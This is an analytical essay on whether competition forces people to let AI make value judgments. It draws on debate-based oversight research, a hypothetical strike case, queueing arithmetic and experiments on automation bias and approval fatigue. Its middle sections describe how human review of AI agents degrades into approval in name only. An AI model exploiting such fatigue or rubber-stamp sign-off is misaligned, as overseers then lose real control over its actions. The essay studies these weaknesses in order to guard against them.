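# Competitive pressure to let AI make value judgments when human deliberation is slower

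## Reserving value questions for people, and the argument that competition prevents it

Advanced AI systems increasingly do work that people cannot easily check. Some proposals for governing them would let AI settle questions of fact but leave questions about what matters to people and their institutions, such as courts, legislatures, company boards and military commanders. One objection is that people often need days, months or years for a question that an AI system answers in seconds, so a firm, an army or a state that waits for them may lose to a rival that does not. This division of labour could then fail even among people who all thought it a good idea, because those who respected it would fall behind.

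### Checking AI work on questions of fact

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of, which works only while the judges can tell good work from bad. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time. The methods researchers have proposed for this problem use AI to help the judges.

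In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge need not be able to work out the answer alone. In the recursive version, the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until the judge has to rule on only one small sub-question. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the next system to match the result.

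Most experiments on debate use questions with a known right answer. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, said his research programme aimed to get reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. In one of its experiments, people who had read a long story argued about it before judges who had not. The judges eventually picked the correct answer about 84 per cent of the time, roughly ten percentage points more than when judges could consult only one, possibly dishonest, adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries as its material. Experimenters need the right answer to know whether a debate has brought the judge closer to it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions,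 so it could not compute the judges' accuracy. Success is not assured on factual questions either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier tests on four games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Some researchers therefore restrict the method explicitly. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting) for an AI that does AI research inside a company. They limit it to conceptual and empirical questions and exclude any that involve value judgments. They add that moral and emotional bias among the judges is probably less common in this field, in the version posted online by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Their restriction does not settle who should decide the excluded questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*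 (2025) proposes building a similar limit into the AI's design. Its "Scientist AI" would only estimate the probabilities of answers to questions about the world and would pursue no goals.

Not everyone reserves value questions for people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an early paper on debate, aimed for AI that reliably does what humans want, which includes identifying the actions that people consider good. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* rejects the idea that once debate has made a system truthful, people could simply ask it what they ought to do. Judges can share standards of evidence, but the people whom an AI system serves value different things, and what each of them asks for may differ from what he or she would want after reflection. Ideally the judge would be the person as he or she would be after that reflection, but no such person exists to give the feedback.

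### Value judgments and who should make them

A value judgment is a decision, not settled by facts alone, about what matters or how to trade one good against another. Deliberation is how people, alone or in institutions, work out what they want and resolve their disagreements. The boundary is the line between questions that AI may settle and value questions reserved for people. Delegation means giving an AI system the effective power to decide, even if a person still signs off on the decision.

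The economist Robin Hanson proposed a comparable split well before today's AI systems, with betting markets handling the factual questions. *Futarchy* describes a scheme in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, speculators bet on which policies would raise it, and a proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would. The measure could cover health, leisure, inequality and the environment as well as output. But someone then has to decide how much extra leisure makes up for a given rise in inequality, and the speculators' information doesn't help with that decision.

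*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that people should choose research priorities even if AI came to know their values perfectly. It draws an analogy with elections. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. On this account, communities form their values partly by deliberating, so there is no finished set of values for an AI to learn beforehand.

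Much depends on whether a decision is legitimate because of its content or because of how people reached it. A reader who cares only about outcomes will see little point in waiting for a vote whose result is already certain. To that reader, Heidari and Mohseni argue instead that human direction is an independent check on the systems whose proposals it judges, which is worth having as long as nobody can confirm by other means that those systems are reliable and pursue human ends. They concede that human judgment can be biased, captured by narrow interests, or slow. They would also let AI make many routine choices, provided people set the standards, can state their reasons for adopting a proposal, and keep real authority to reject it.

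*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) draws a similar line for American government agencies. Deciding whether an applicant's medical condition meets the legal definition of disability is mostly a matter of fitting facts to criteria, and Caputo expects AI to do much of that work well. Setting an air quality standard involves both facts and values, because epidemiology can show what harm a pollutant does, but the agency must also decide how much cost a given reduction in risk is worth. On openly contested trade-offs, such as privacy against security in surveillance, Caputo wants AI to lay out the options and identify who would gain and lose, and to leave the choice to democratic institutions. An agency that let the system choose would risk what he calls "values laundering," in which a political choice passes for a neutral calculation.

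### A lawful strike on a commander in ceasefire talks

Before aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) strike a target, a legal adviser answers the question "Could we hit it?" and a policy adviser answers "Should we hit it?", according to the RAF's *InsideAIR Podcast Episode 83*. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, describes a hypothetical case in which the two answers may differ.

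A senior enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, is in a compound in a crowded district. Intelligence staff have identified him, and the civilian harm they expect is within the limits of proportionality, so a strike would be lawful. But the compound is close to an important cultural site, and the commander is talking to a faction that has been exploring ceasefire terms through a secret channel that took months to build. A strike would almost certainly end the talks and produce images that allied governments would struggle to defend, while support at home is already weakening. Then the commander gets ready to leave, and nobody knows where he is going.

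Much of this is fact or forecast: whether the man in the compound is the commander, how many civilians would probably die, how likely the talks are to end the fighting if they continue, and how likely the coalition is to find him again if he leaves. An AI system might answer all of these questions better than a staff officer. Some answers can never be checked, because after a strike nobody can observe how the talks would have gone, but the questions are still factual.

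Even perfect forecasts would leave value judgments to make, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the coalition holds its fire, the commander will cause the deaths of 40 of its soldiers, and the talks have a 20 per cent chance of producing a ceasefire that would save 300 local civilians. A strike saves the soldiers and ends the talks. Waiting saves 60 civilians on average (0.2 × 300) and loses 40 soldiers. If every life counts the same, the coalition should wait. If its government counts one of its own soldiers as two foreign civilians, the comparison becomes 60 against 80 and it should strike. The decision changes once a soldier counts as more than 1.5 civilians, and forecasts cannot determine whether the right weight is above or below that. A decision-maker who dislikes gambling might also prefer saving 40 lives for certain to a one-in-five chance of saving 300, and that attitude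 to risk is a value judgment too.

Summers writes that no algorithm resolves the case and that a human being must weigh the values and accept accountability. The first claim is too strong if taken literally, because a program could resolve the case immediately if someone specified how much weight to give each value. The stronger point is about who has the standing to set those weights and who is accountable for the result.

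The two advisers' questions only roughly match the distinction between facts and values. "Could we" includes a value judgment, because someone decided earlier how much civilian harm a given military advantage may justify, and the legal adviser now applies that limit. "Should we" also depends on many facts, such as how allies would react.

In practice, value questions are even harder to separate from factual ones. Caputo points out that value choices can be hidden in a system's technical settings, such as the error rates its designers tolerate. Other things being equal, a targeting system tuned to miss fewer combatants will wrongly flag more civilians, so whoever tunes it decides how to trade one error against the other. Heidari and Mohseni make a related point about science, where how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Even deciding that someone has been "positively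 identified" involves that kind of choice. Summers also warns that AI can determine which options a commander sees. If the software leaves out "follow him and keep the talks alive", no person gets to decide the value question.

Reserving value questions for people is also difficult because people can restate almost any value question as a forecast. "What would the minister decide?" has a factual answer, and an AI system that knew the minister's record might predict it well. If officers then act on the prediction without asking the minister, they have delegated the decision, even though the AI formally answered only a factual question. Any workable boundary has to cover such cases, and drawing it also involves value judgments.

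### The argument from competition

Summers reports the military version of the argument, which holds that rivals are aggressively pursuing AI-enabled warfare and that a country that does not match their pace will fall behind and eventually suffer strategic defeat. Writing after a war between the United States and Iran in which AI helped to pick targets at unprecedented speed, he calls this logic incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. The same reasoning applies to firms and governments. In the general argument, delay means the time between someone raising a question and someone answering it, and competitive pressure means the loss, relative to rivals, that an actor can expect from keeping a slower procedure.

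1. Some decisions turn on value judgments.
2. People answer value questions more slowly than AI does.
3. In some contests the delay costs enough to lose.
4. Actors in those contests therefore delegate, openly or in effect, or rivals that delegate displace them.
5. Neither law nor agreement stops this.

The argument's conclusion is that AI comes to settle more and more of the questions people meant to keep for themselves, possibly without anyone choosing this. If this happens across many fields, it could contribute to gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states.

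The word "some" in premises 1 and 3 makes them easy to defend, but it also limits the argument to contests in which delay decides the outcome. To extend the argument to courts or legislatures that face no fast rival, its defenders must also claim that the winners of the fast contests come to control these slower institutions, or that habits of delegation spread to them.

Premise 1 would be false if good enough forecasts ended all disagreement about what to do. A more promising objection is that people could fix their values in advance, for example by setting the weight of 1.5 before the war. They would still make a value judgment, but they would make it before the decision that competition forces them to hurry.

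A critic could challenge premise 2 by showing that human deliberation accounts for little of the delay. Caputo's example of slow government is a revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years and involved processing 700,000 public comments. Some of that time went to scientific evidence and to paperwork to guard against lawsuits, so the total does not show how long the value question alone would have taken. The premise would also fail if people with better procedures could answer as fast as the competition requires. Heidari and Mohseni's view suggests a more radical objection, which is that if a community's answer has authority only because the community deliberated, a machine's quick output does not answer the same question.

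Premise 3 is about consequences, so the evidence against it would be contests in which faster deciders do no better than slower ones, or in which hasty mistakes do more harm than the time saved does good. Summers's strike could be such a mistake if it split the coalition. To refute the premise outright, critics would have to show this in every contest that matters. Showing that delay rarely decides the outcome, or does so only when the stakes are small, would still narrow the conclusion.

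To test premise 4, an investigator could check whether actors under heavy competitive pressure have kept people making the value judgments and survived. Formal rules are poor evidence either way, since the premise counts delegation "in effect", where a person signs without really deciding. The investigator would have to look at how long reviewers spend on a case, what information they have, and whether they ever reject what the system recommends. If actors stayed competitive by delegating only the factual work, that would also count against the premise.

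Premise 5 is false if some law or agreement holds under pressure. Summers thinks allied governments should decide now which judgments to reserve for people, before these systems are fully part of military routine. Such a rule would refute the premise only if competitors could detect violations and had reason to comply even when cheating would give them a short-term advantage. A law that binds only one side could leave that side's rivals with their advantage.

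## Delay, limited capacity and approval in name only

The claim that people answer value questions more slowly than AI covers two problems. The first is delay. A minister may need two days to decide a single case. The second is limited review capacity, meaning that people can properly consider only so many cases in a given period. A moderator who takes one minute per post still cannot judge 5,000 posts in a working day. Either problem can put an organization at a competitive disadvantage, and limited capacity can also lead people to approve cases they haven't properly considered.

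In citizens' assemblies, members of the public study a policy question and write recommendations. The assemblies met for an average of 18.8 days spread over 47 weeks, according to OECD figures published in 2020. That average covers only six assemblies, in Canada and Ireland, with about 90 members each. The more common citizens' jury is quicker, at 4.1 days over five weeks in the same figures. The revision of the American fine-particle limit, Caputo's example of slow government, took three years.

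Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn of its programming assistant, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. A language model asked for a view on electoral reform would also reply within seconds or minutes. However, dividing 47 weeks by 45 seconds would not meaningfully measure AI's advantage, because writing code is a different task from recommending an electoral system.

Meetings took up only 19 days, or about 6 per cent, of the assemblies' 47 weeks. Members can use the gaps between meetings to read and reconsider, though the gaps presumably also exist because members have jobs and families. Better scheduling could remove much of the delay, but even 19 consecutive days would be far slower than a system that replies in under a minute.

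### A human step in an automated process

A slow human step matters more when the other steps are fast. Amdahl's law, formulated in 1967 for computers that split a calculation among many processors, quantifies this. If a share *p* of the work becomes *N* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times faster. The speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *N* gets. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this formula to AI-assisted work, with AI agents in place of the processors and human thought as the part that does not speed up.

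Suppose a procurement decision takes ten days, of which people spend two on the value judgment and eight on gathering and analysing information. Then *p* is 0.8, and the limit is 1 / 0.2, a fivefold speed-up. If AI does the eight days' work 20 times faster, that work takes 0.4 days and the whole decision takes 2.4 days. If AI does that work instantly, the decision still takes two days.

A competitor that also lets AI make the value judgments avoids this limit. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the AI takes negligible time to make each judgment.

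| Speed-up of the other work | Total with human judgment | Total without it | Speed advantage of skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 8 days | 1.25 times |
| 20 times | 2.4 days | 0.4 days | 6 times |
| 100 times | 2.08 days | 0.08 days | 26 times |

The human judgment takes two days in every row, but the advantage of skipping it grows from a quarter to a factor of 26. An organisation that automates only its factual work, following the recommended division of labour, makes the remaining human step more conspicuous and more tempting to remove. The absolute saving is always two days, however, and whether that matters depends on the contest.

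The formula assumes that steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted chip design, cautions that real work is less orderly and that its duration depends on which tasks have to wait for others. If people could deliberate while the analysts were still working, the original ten days would shrink to eight. After a 20-fold speed-up, the same overlap would save at most 0.4 days, so it helps least where the pressure is greatest. Fixed meeting dates can also cancel the benefit of faster analysis. If the committee meets on Friday, finishing a report on Tuesday instead of Thursday does not bring the decision forward.

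Organisations may also use faster tools to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law (1988), a counterpart to Amdahl's law, for this possibility. An agency might keep its two-day deliberation and let AI prepare many more cases, but people would then have to consider all of them.

### When cases arrive faster than people can consider them

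Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases and need ten minutes per case. Together they can review 720 cases a day, but an AI system prepares 3,000. If the reviewers keep to ten minutes per case, the backlog grows by 2,280 cases a day. If they review every case the day it arrives, each gets 2.4 minutes. The agency would need 84 reviewers to give all 3,000 cases ten minutes. It could also have people examine only 24 per cent of the cases, perhaps chosen by what is at stake, and let the AI decide the rest.

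When cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, the backlog grows and each new case waits longer. Little's law holds that the average number of items in a stable queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there. If 720 cases arrive and leave each day and 3,600 are waiting, the average wait is five days. The law concerns long-run averages, so it does not strictly apply to a growing queue, but dividing the backlog by the daily output still gives the wait for a new case if reviewers take cases in order. After 20 working days, the agency has 45,600 cases outstanding, so a case that arrives then waits about 63 working days for a ten-minute review.

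Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates workload as the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, and compares it with the reviewer time available. If workload grows by a constant percentage each year while the institution adds a constant number of reviewers, workload eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. At 30 per cent annual growth, doubling the initial capacity postpones that moment by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95 per cent of the workload postpones it by 11.4 years.

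If capacity stays fixed while demand keeps growing, the share of demand that people can review must fall towards zero. To keep the backlog from growing without bound, the institution cannot, on average, admit more work than its reviewers complete, so the amount admitted stays roughly constant. In the example, 720 cases are 24 per cent of 3,000. If demand grew by 30 per cent a year, 720 cases would be about 6.5 per cent of it after five years and 1.7 per cent after ten.

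Naito's arithmetic is correct, but he has not calibrated his model on any institution, so its relevance depends on whether demand grows like this. He reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A single month is weak evidence of growth over a decade. Naito also limits his claim to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patents, lawsuits and academic papers. A hospital whose own staff treat a given number of patients may be able to keep up. A firm can likewise limit how many proposals its own AI systems generate, although a rival that accepts proposals without reading them would not need to.

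Having AI check the facts while people make the value judgments could relieve the reviewers. If eight of the ten minutes spent on each case go on checking facts, and AI can do that reliably, reviewers need only two minutes per case and can handle 3,600 cases a day, more than the 3,000 that arrive. If the caseload grew by 30 per cent a year, it would pass 3,600 a day after about eight months. If it grew slowly, the relief would last much longer. In either case, the relief depends on reviewers being able to weigh what is at stake without first working through the facts themselves.

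A lower average handling time does not guarantee a shorter wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) compares a team that does each task by hand in about an hour with a team that spends half an hour checking an AI draft. In the example, the second team misses an error in 15 per cent of the drafts, and each missed error causes much more work later. Average human time still falls from 1 hour to 0.85 hours. But tasks arrive at random, and one very long task delays everything behind it, so the average wait depends on the mean of the squared handling time as well as on the mean handling time.

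With one new task every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the team using AI, though both take about 93 minutes once the time spent on the task itself is included. Above about 0.76 new tasks an hour, the team using AI has the shorter wait, because the manual team is so close to its limit that any saving in average task time shortens the wait considerably. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the waits are roughly five hours for the manual team and three for the team using AI. The numbers were chosen for illustration, but the example gives managers a reason to measure waiting and later repairs before they conclude that AI has eased the load on their reviewers.

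### How overload turns review into approval in name only

An overloaded agency may avoid a backlog by having staff sign off on decisions without considering them. Approval in name only is a human sign-off given without the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise. The agency has then delegated the decision to the AI, even though its records show a person approving every case.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, analyse this for software teams in which AI agents write code and a person must approve each change. They use *G* for the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, and *H* for the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. In the agency above, *G* is 3,000 a day and *H*, for all the reviewers together, is 720. While *G* is no greater than *H*, reviewers can work out what each decision does and how it might go wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar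 argue that once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor *τ*, reviewers have too little time to understand each decision. They then rely on signals that are quick to check, such as a green mark showing that the code passed its automated tests. As a result, nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and an understanding of it.

Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding more automated tests, the usual response to bad approvals, makes the problem worse. Each additional passing test gives a hurried reviewer another reason not to read the code, without giving them more time to read it. As teams get used to this, they may stop expecting reviewers to read the code. Even good tests can have this effect, because they check only what somebody specified beforehand, which may not include whether the change was a good idea.

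The paper is a conceptual argument without data. Nobody has measured *τ*, and the claim that review collapses at a threshold, instead of getting steadily worse, is an assumption. The evidence Naito cites from patent offices concerns milder time pressure. When a promotion reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid, but there was no sign that examination had stopped. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the number of AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error also still has to be established.

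Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion also requires that the organisation value output over careful checking. An agency that refused to act on unread cases would have a long queue, but its approvals would be real. Competitive pressure makes that refusal hard to sustain, so the two problems of slowness are hard to separate in practice.

Economists described approval in name only long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows little about the options and some of them would be very bad, she often does best to accept whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority. In their model, a superior with too many subordinates or too little time before a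 decision is due investigates less, and so loses real authority while keeping all her formal authority.

They express this in a formula. Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns enough to choose for herself, *e* the probability that the subordinate has a proposal, and *B* the best option's value to her. Let *α* be the fraction of *B* that she gets on average from the option the subordinate likes best. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her own research, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

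The agency's reviewers can inform themselves about 24 per cent of cases, so *E* is 0.24. With an AI system that always has a recommendation, *e* is 1, and the system has real authority over the other 76 per cent. If *α* is 0.95, the agency still gets about 96 per cent of the best possible result, and approving most cases unread looks sensible. If *α* is 0.5, it gets 62 per cent. On value questions, *α* depends on how closely the system's priorities match those of the people it serves, and reviewers who no longer read the cases will struggle to notice a mismatch.

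Aghion and Tirole also found that some overload at the top is good for a firm, because overloaded managers overrule their subordinates less often, and subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. An AI system presumably needs no such encouragement to put in effort, so this reason for tolerating overload among human managers would not apply to it.

Even a conscientious reviewer may respond to a queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewing one draft delays everyone waiting behind it, so reviewers examine only drafts whose risk of error justifies the delay. In one calculation, making risky drafts more frequent increases congestion, which raises the risk at which a reviewer starts to check from about 11 to 33 per cent. A reviewer would therefore check a draft with a one-in-five chance of error in the quieter setting but not in the busier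 one. Both decisions are rational, so telling reviewers to be more careful would not help much unless the queue also got shorter.

### Experiments on reviewers who work with AI

People can approve badly even when they have time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It adds that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

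Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. AI advice improved the experts' performance overall, but experts changed from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors in such cases were larger. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

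Extra effort, like lack of time, can weaken human review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether correcting a suggestion required extra work, and whether accurate workers earned a bonus. Participants who had to do extra work to correct errors made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. In many offices, approving takes one click while refusing requires a written justification. The experiment suggests that this difference alone will produce some undeserved approvals.

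Another problem is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's programming assistant, which asks permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

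Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check it had developed, so it had an interest in showing that people perform poorly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Even so, their failure rate on a clearly dangerous command was 86 per cent, so they could do much better at their own jobs and still miss many dangerous commands.

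Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of individual requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the assistant proposes. A high approval rate proves little on its own, since most commands are harmless. But the difference between the two rates suggests that people are more willing to disagree with a whole plan than with one step in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

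Other research is more encouraging about professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The pathologists' 7 per cent fits this pattern. It is much lower than the failure rate among Anthropic's testers, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A senior official who cares about a decision and has time to look at it may therefore review it better than these experiments suggest.

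None of the three experiments tested value judgments. Like most experiments on debate, they counted mistakes against known right answers. People might resist advice more strongly on matters they care about, or they might give way more easily on value questions because no later event will show that they were wrong. An employer could test its reviewers by inserting a case that breaks one of its existing policies, but this would show only whether they apply old value judgments, not whether they are still making new ones.

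### Losing the ability to review

Mitchell and colleagues describe a longer-term worry as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. As a machine takes over more of the work, its human operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, but must still step in when something unusual happens. Reviewers of AI agents may similarly lose the expertise they need to judge the agents' work, and newcomers may never acquire it.

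They also describe how poor review could reinforce itself. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training that rewards human approval can favour confident summaries and simplified plans, even if no developer intends it. These are easy to accept, which makes careful review even less likely. Their account is a hypothesis, and they do not measure the effect in a deployed system.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. It replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. It also argues that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but the evidence for lasting harm is thinner than the paper's slogan implies. Much of it concerns people who use AI for their own work, such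 as writing essays, so it does not isolate the effect of supervising AI. Organisations could also require reviewers to do some cases unaided, though this would take more time.

The worry is most serious for rare, high-stakes decisions. A commander facing Summers's choice between a lawful strike and secret ceasefire talks may already have approved hundreds of routine strikes that week, nearly all as the software recommended. The commander would have to notice that this case was different before deciding to spend more time on it.

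## Ways to keep human judgment and lose less time

A commander who approves hundreds of strikes is short of time partly because each one needs a separate decision when it comes up. But people can also judge a whole class of cases beforehand, judge only some of the cases, or review a decision after it has taken effect. The main reply to premise 2, the claim that people answer value questions more slowly than AI, is that slow deliberation causes much less delay if it can happen outside the fast process.

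People can set rules in advance, decide for themselves when a mistake would be permanent, use AI to deliberate faster, or let AI predict their verdicts and check a sample of the predictions. With any of these methods, human approval can become a formality. One can check by asking whether people's verdicts could still change what happens.

### Rules set in advance

With automated air defences, people already decide in advance whether to shoot at an incoming missile, because an operator would have no time to debate it during an attack. Summers notes in War on the Rocks that these systems can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of situations and within parameters that people set beforehand.

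One deliberation then serves many cases. Suppose the agency with 3,000 cases a day asks a citizens' assembly of 90 people to write its policy, and they meet for 19 six-hour days. That is 10,260 hours of human attention. Over 250 working days the policy covers 750,000 cases, so each case takes about 49 seconds of the assembly's time, compared with ten minutes of a reviewer's, and no case has to wait for the assembly.

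The deliberation itself can still be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rule for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the rule took account of time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a recipient could expect. Critics asked whether this was fair to older patients and whether it neglected medical urgency. The process of changing the rule took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. It produced an algorithm that weighed ten variables and that doctors and patient groups widely praised. Once such a rule exists, nobody has to reargue age and urgency each time a kidney becomes available, but until then kidneys are allocated under the old rule.

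Rules written in advance apply people's verdicts to the cases they foresaw, but can go wrong in others. Under a rule allowing any lawful strike on an identified enemy commander, the man in Summers's compound would have died unless its drafters had thought of secret ceasefire talks. They could add an instruction to stop and ask a person about any case that looks unusual, but if an AI system decides what looks unusual, people judge only the exceptions it detects. They could also write a rule broad enough to cover every case, such as "strike only if the political consequences are acceptable", but the AI would then decide what is acceptable, so the drafters would have delegated the value judgment while appearing to settle it.

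A decision-maker bound to a rule is also vulnerable to anyone who can adapt to it, as Iakovlev (2026) points out in *Adversarial Elicitation*. An enemy who learns that a system never fires near hospitals can put missile launchers next to one. Keeping the rule secret would help, but it would also keep the public from debating it.

### Sorting cases by whether people can undo them

An agency can let AI make provisional decisions and have its reviewers concentrate on cases where a mistake would be permanent. The 20 reviewers have 7,200 minutes a day between them. Suppose 200 of the 3,000 cases are irreversible. Spending 30 minutes on each, three times the usual, takes 6,000 minutes. The remaining 1,200 minutes cover a random sample of 120 other cases at ten minutes each, which leaves 2,680 cases that no person reviews.

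If people would reject the AI's decision in 5 per cent of the 2,800 reversible cases, there are 140 bad decisions a day, and about six of them will be in the sample. The other 134 stand unless someone complains. The sample is more useful for finding patterns. After 20 working days it contains 2,400 cases, enough to estimate the rate of bad decisions to within about one percentage point. The agency can then change the policy and reopen similar cases. Rare problems take longer to find. A problem that affects three cases a day will turn up in the sample about once every eight working days.

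Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that irreversible actions are uncommon. The company used its model Claude to classify 998,481 actions by AI agents, such as running a command or sending an email. About 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. However, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A single case may also involve many actions. If each case took 50 actions and the irreversible ones were spread at random, about a third of cases would include at least one.

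Users of Claude Code seem to move towards this kind of supervision as they gain experience. New users let it run without asking for approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. An interruption shows that a person's judgment can still change what happens, which a high approval rate does not. Few of the interruptions concerned values, though. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply technical context or corrections, and only 5 per cent were because users had changed their requirements.

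Whether people can undo a decision also depends on when they try. An agency can pay a wrongly refused benefit a month late, but by then the family may have lost its home. A social network can restore a political post it wrongly removed, but the election may already be over. Provisional decisions therefore need a review deadline that falls before the damage becomes permanent. Reviewers also have to be free to reverse these decisions, which becomes harder once thousands of others depend on them.

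Somebody must also decide which cases count as serious, which is a value judgment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the software around an AI model can include approval checkpoints, which limit what the system may do on its own. People can decide in advance where to put these checkpoints. If the AI sorts the cases, a serious one it labels routine may never reach a reviewer. Summers calls a similar problem in military targeting the "triage trap". The random sample offers some protection, because reviewers who find irreversible cases in it know that the sorting has failed.

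### Using AI to deliberate faster

The best-known attempt to speed up deliberation itself is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In small groups, each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best ones. The members ranked these themselves, criticised the winner, and voted on revised versions.

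Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many also changed their views, and the groups ended up less divided. The findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British population. The preference was moderate, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

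A full round on one question took about 15 minutes. This isn't comparable to the 19 days of a citizens' assembly, whose members also spend time learning about the subject. The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and that was the only time it saved in the round. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The larger gain may be in capacity, since software can mediate for many groups at once when there are too few trained human mediators.

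Later trials of AI systems that joined a live conversation had mixed results. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 281 groups, with 1,475 members, chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member had information that the others lacked. An AI facilitator got groups to share more of this information, but neither AI nor human facilitators had a significant effect on the final choice.

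Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found that an AI facilitator did improve the final choice in a similar task. They asked 138 groups of three to choose among candidates for a university post, again with the relevant information split between the members. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't told which candidate was best. With the AI, 52 of 92 groups (56.5 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6 per cent) without it.

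Both tasks had a right answer. In the second, it was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. The result is good evidence that AI can help a committee pool its facts within a few minutes, which would leave more time for the value judgment. It does not show that AI helps people decide how much weight to give teaching relative to research.

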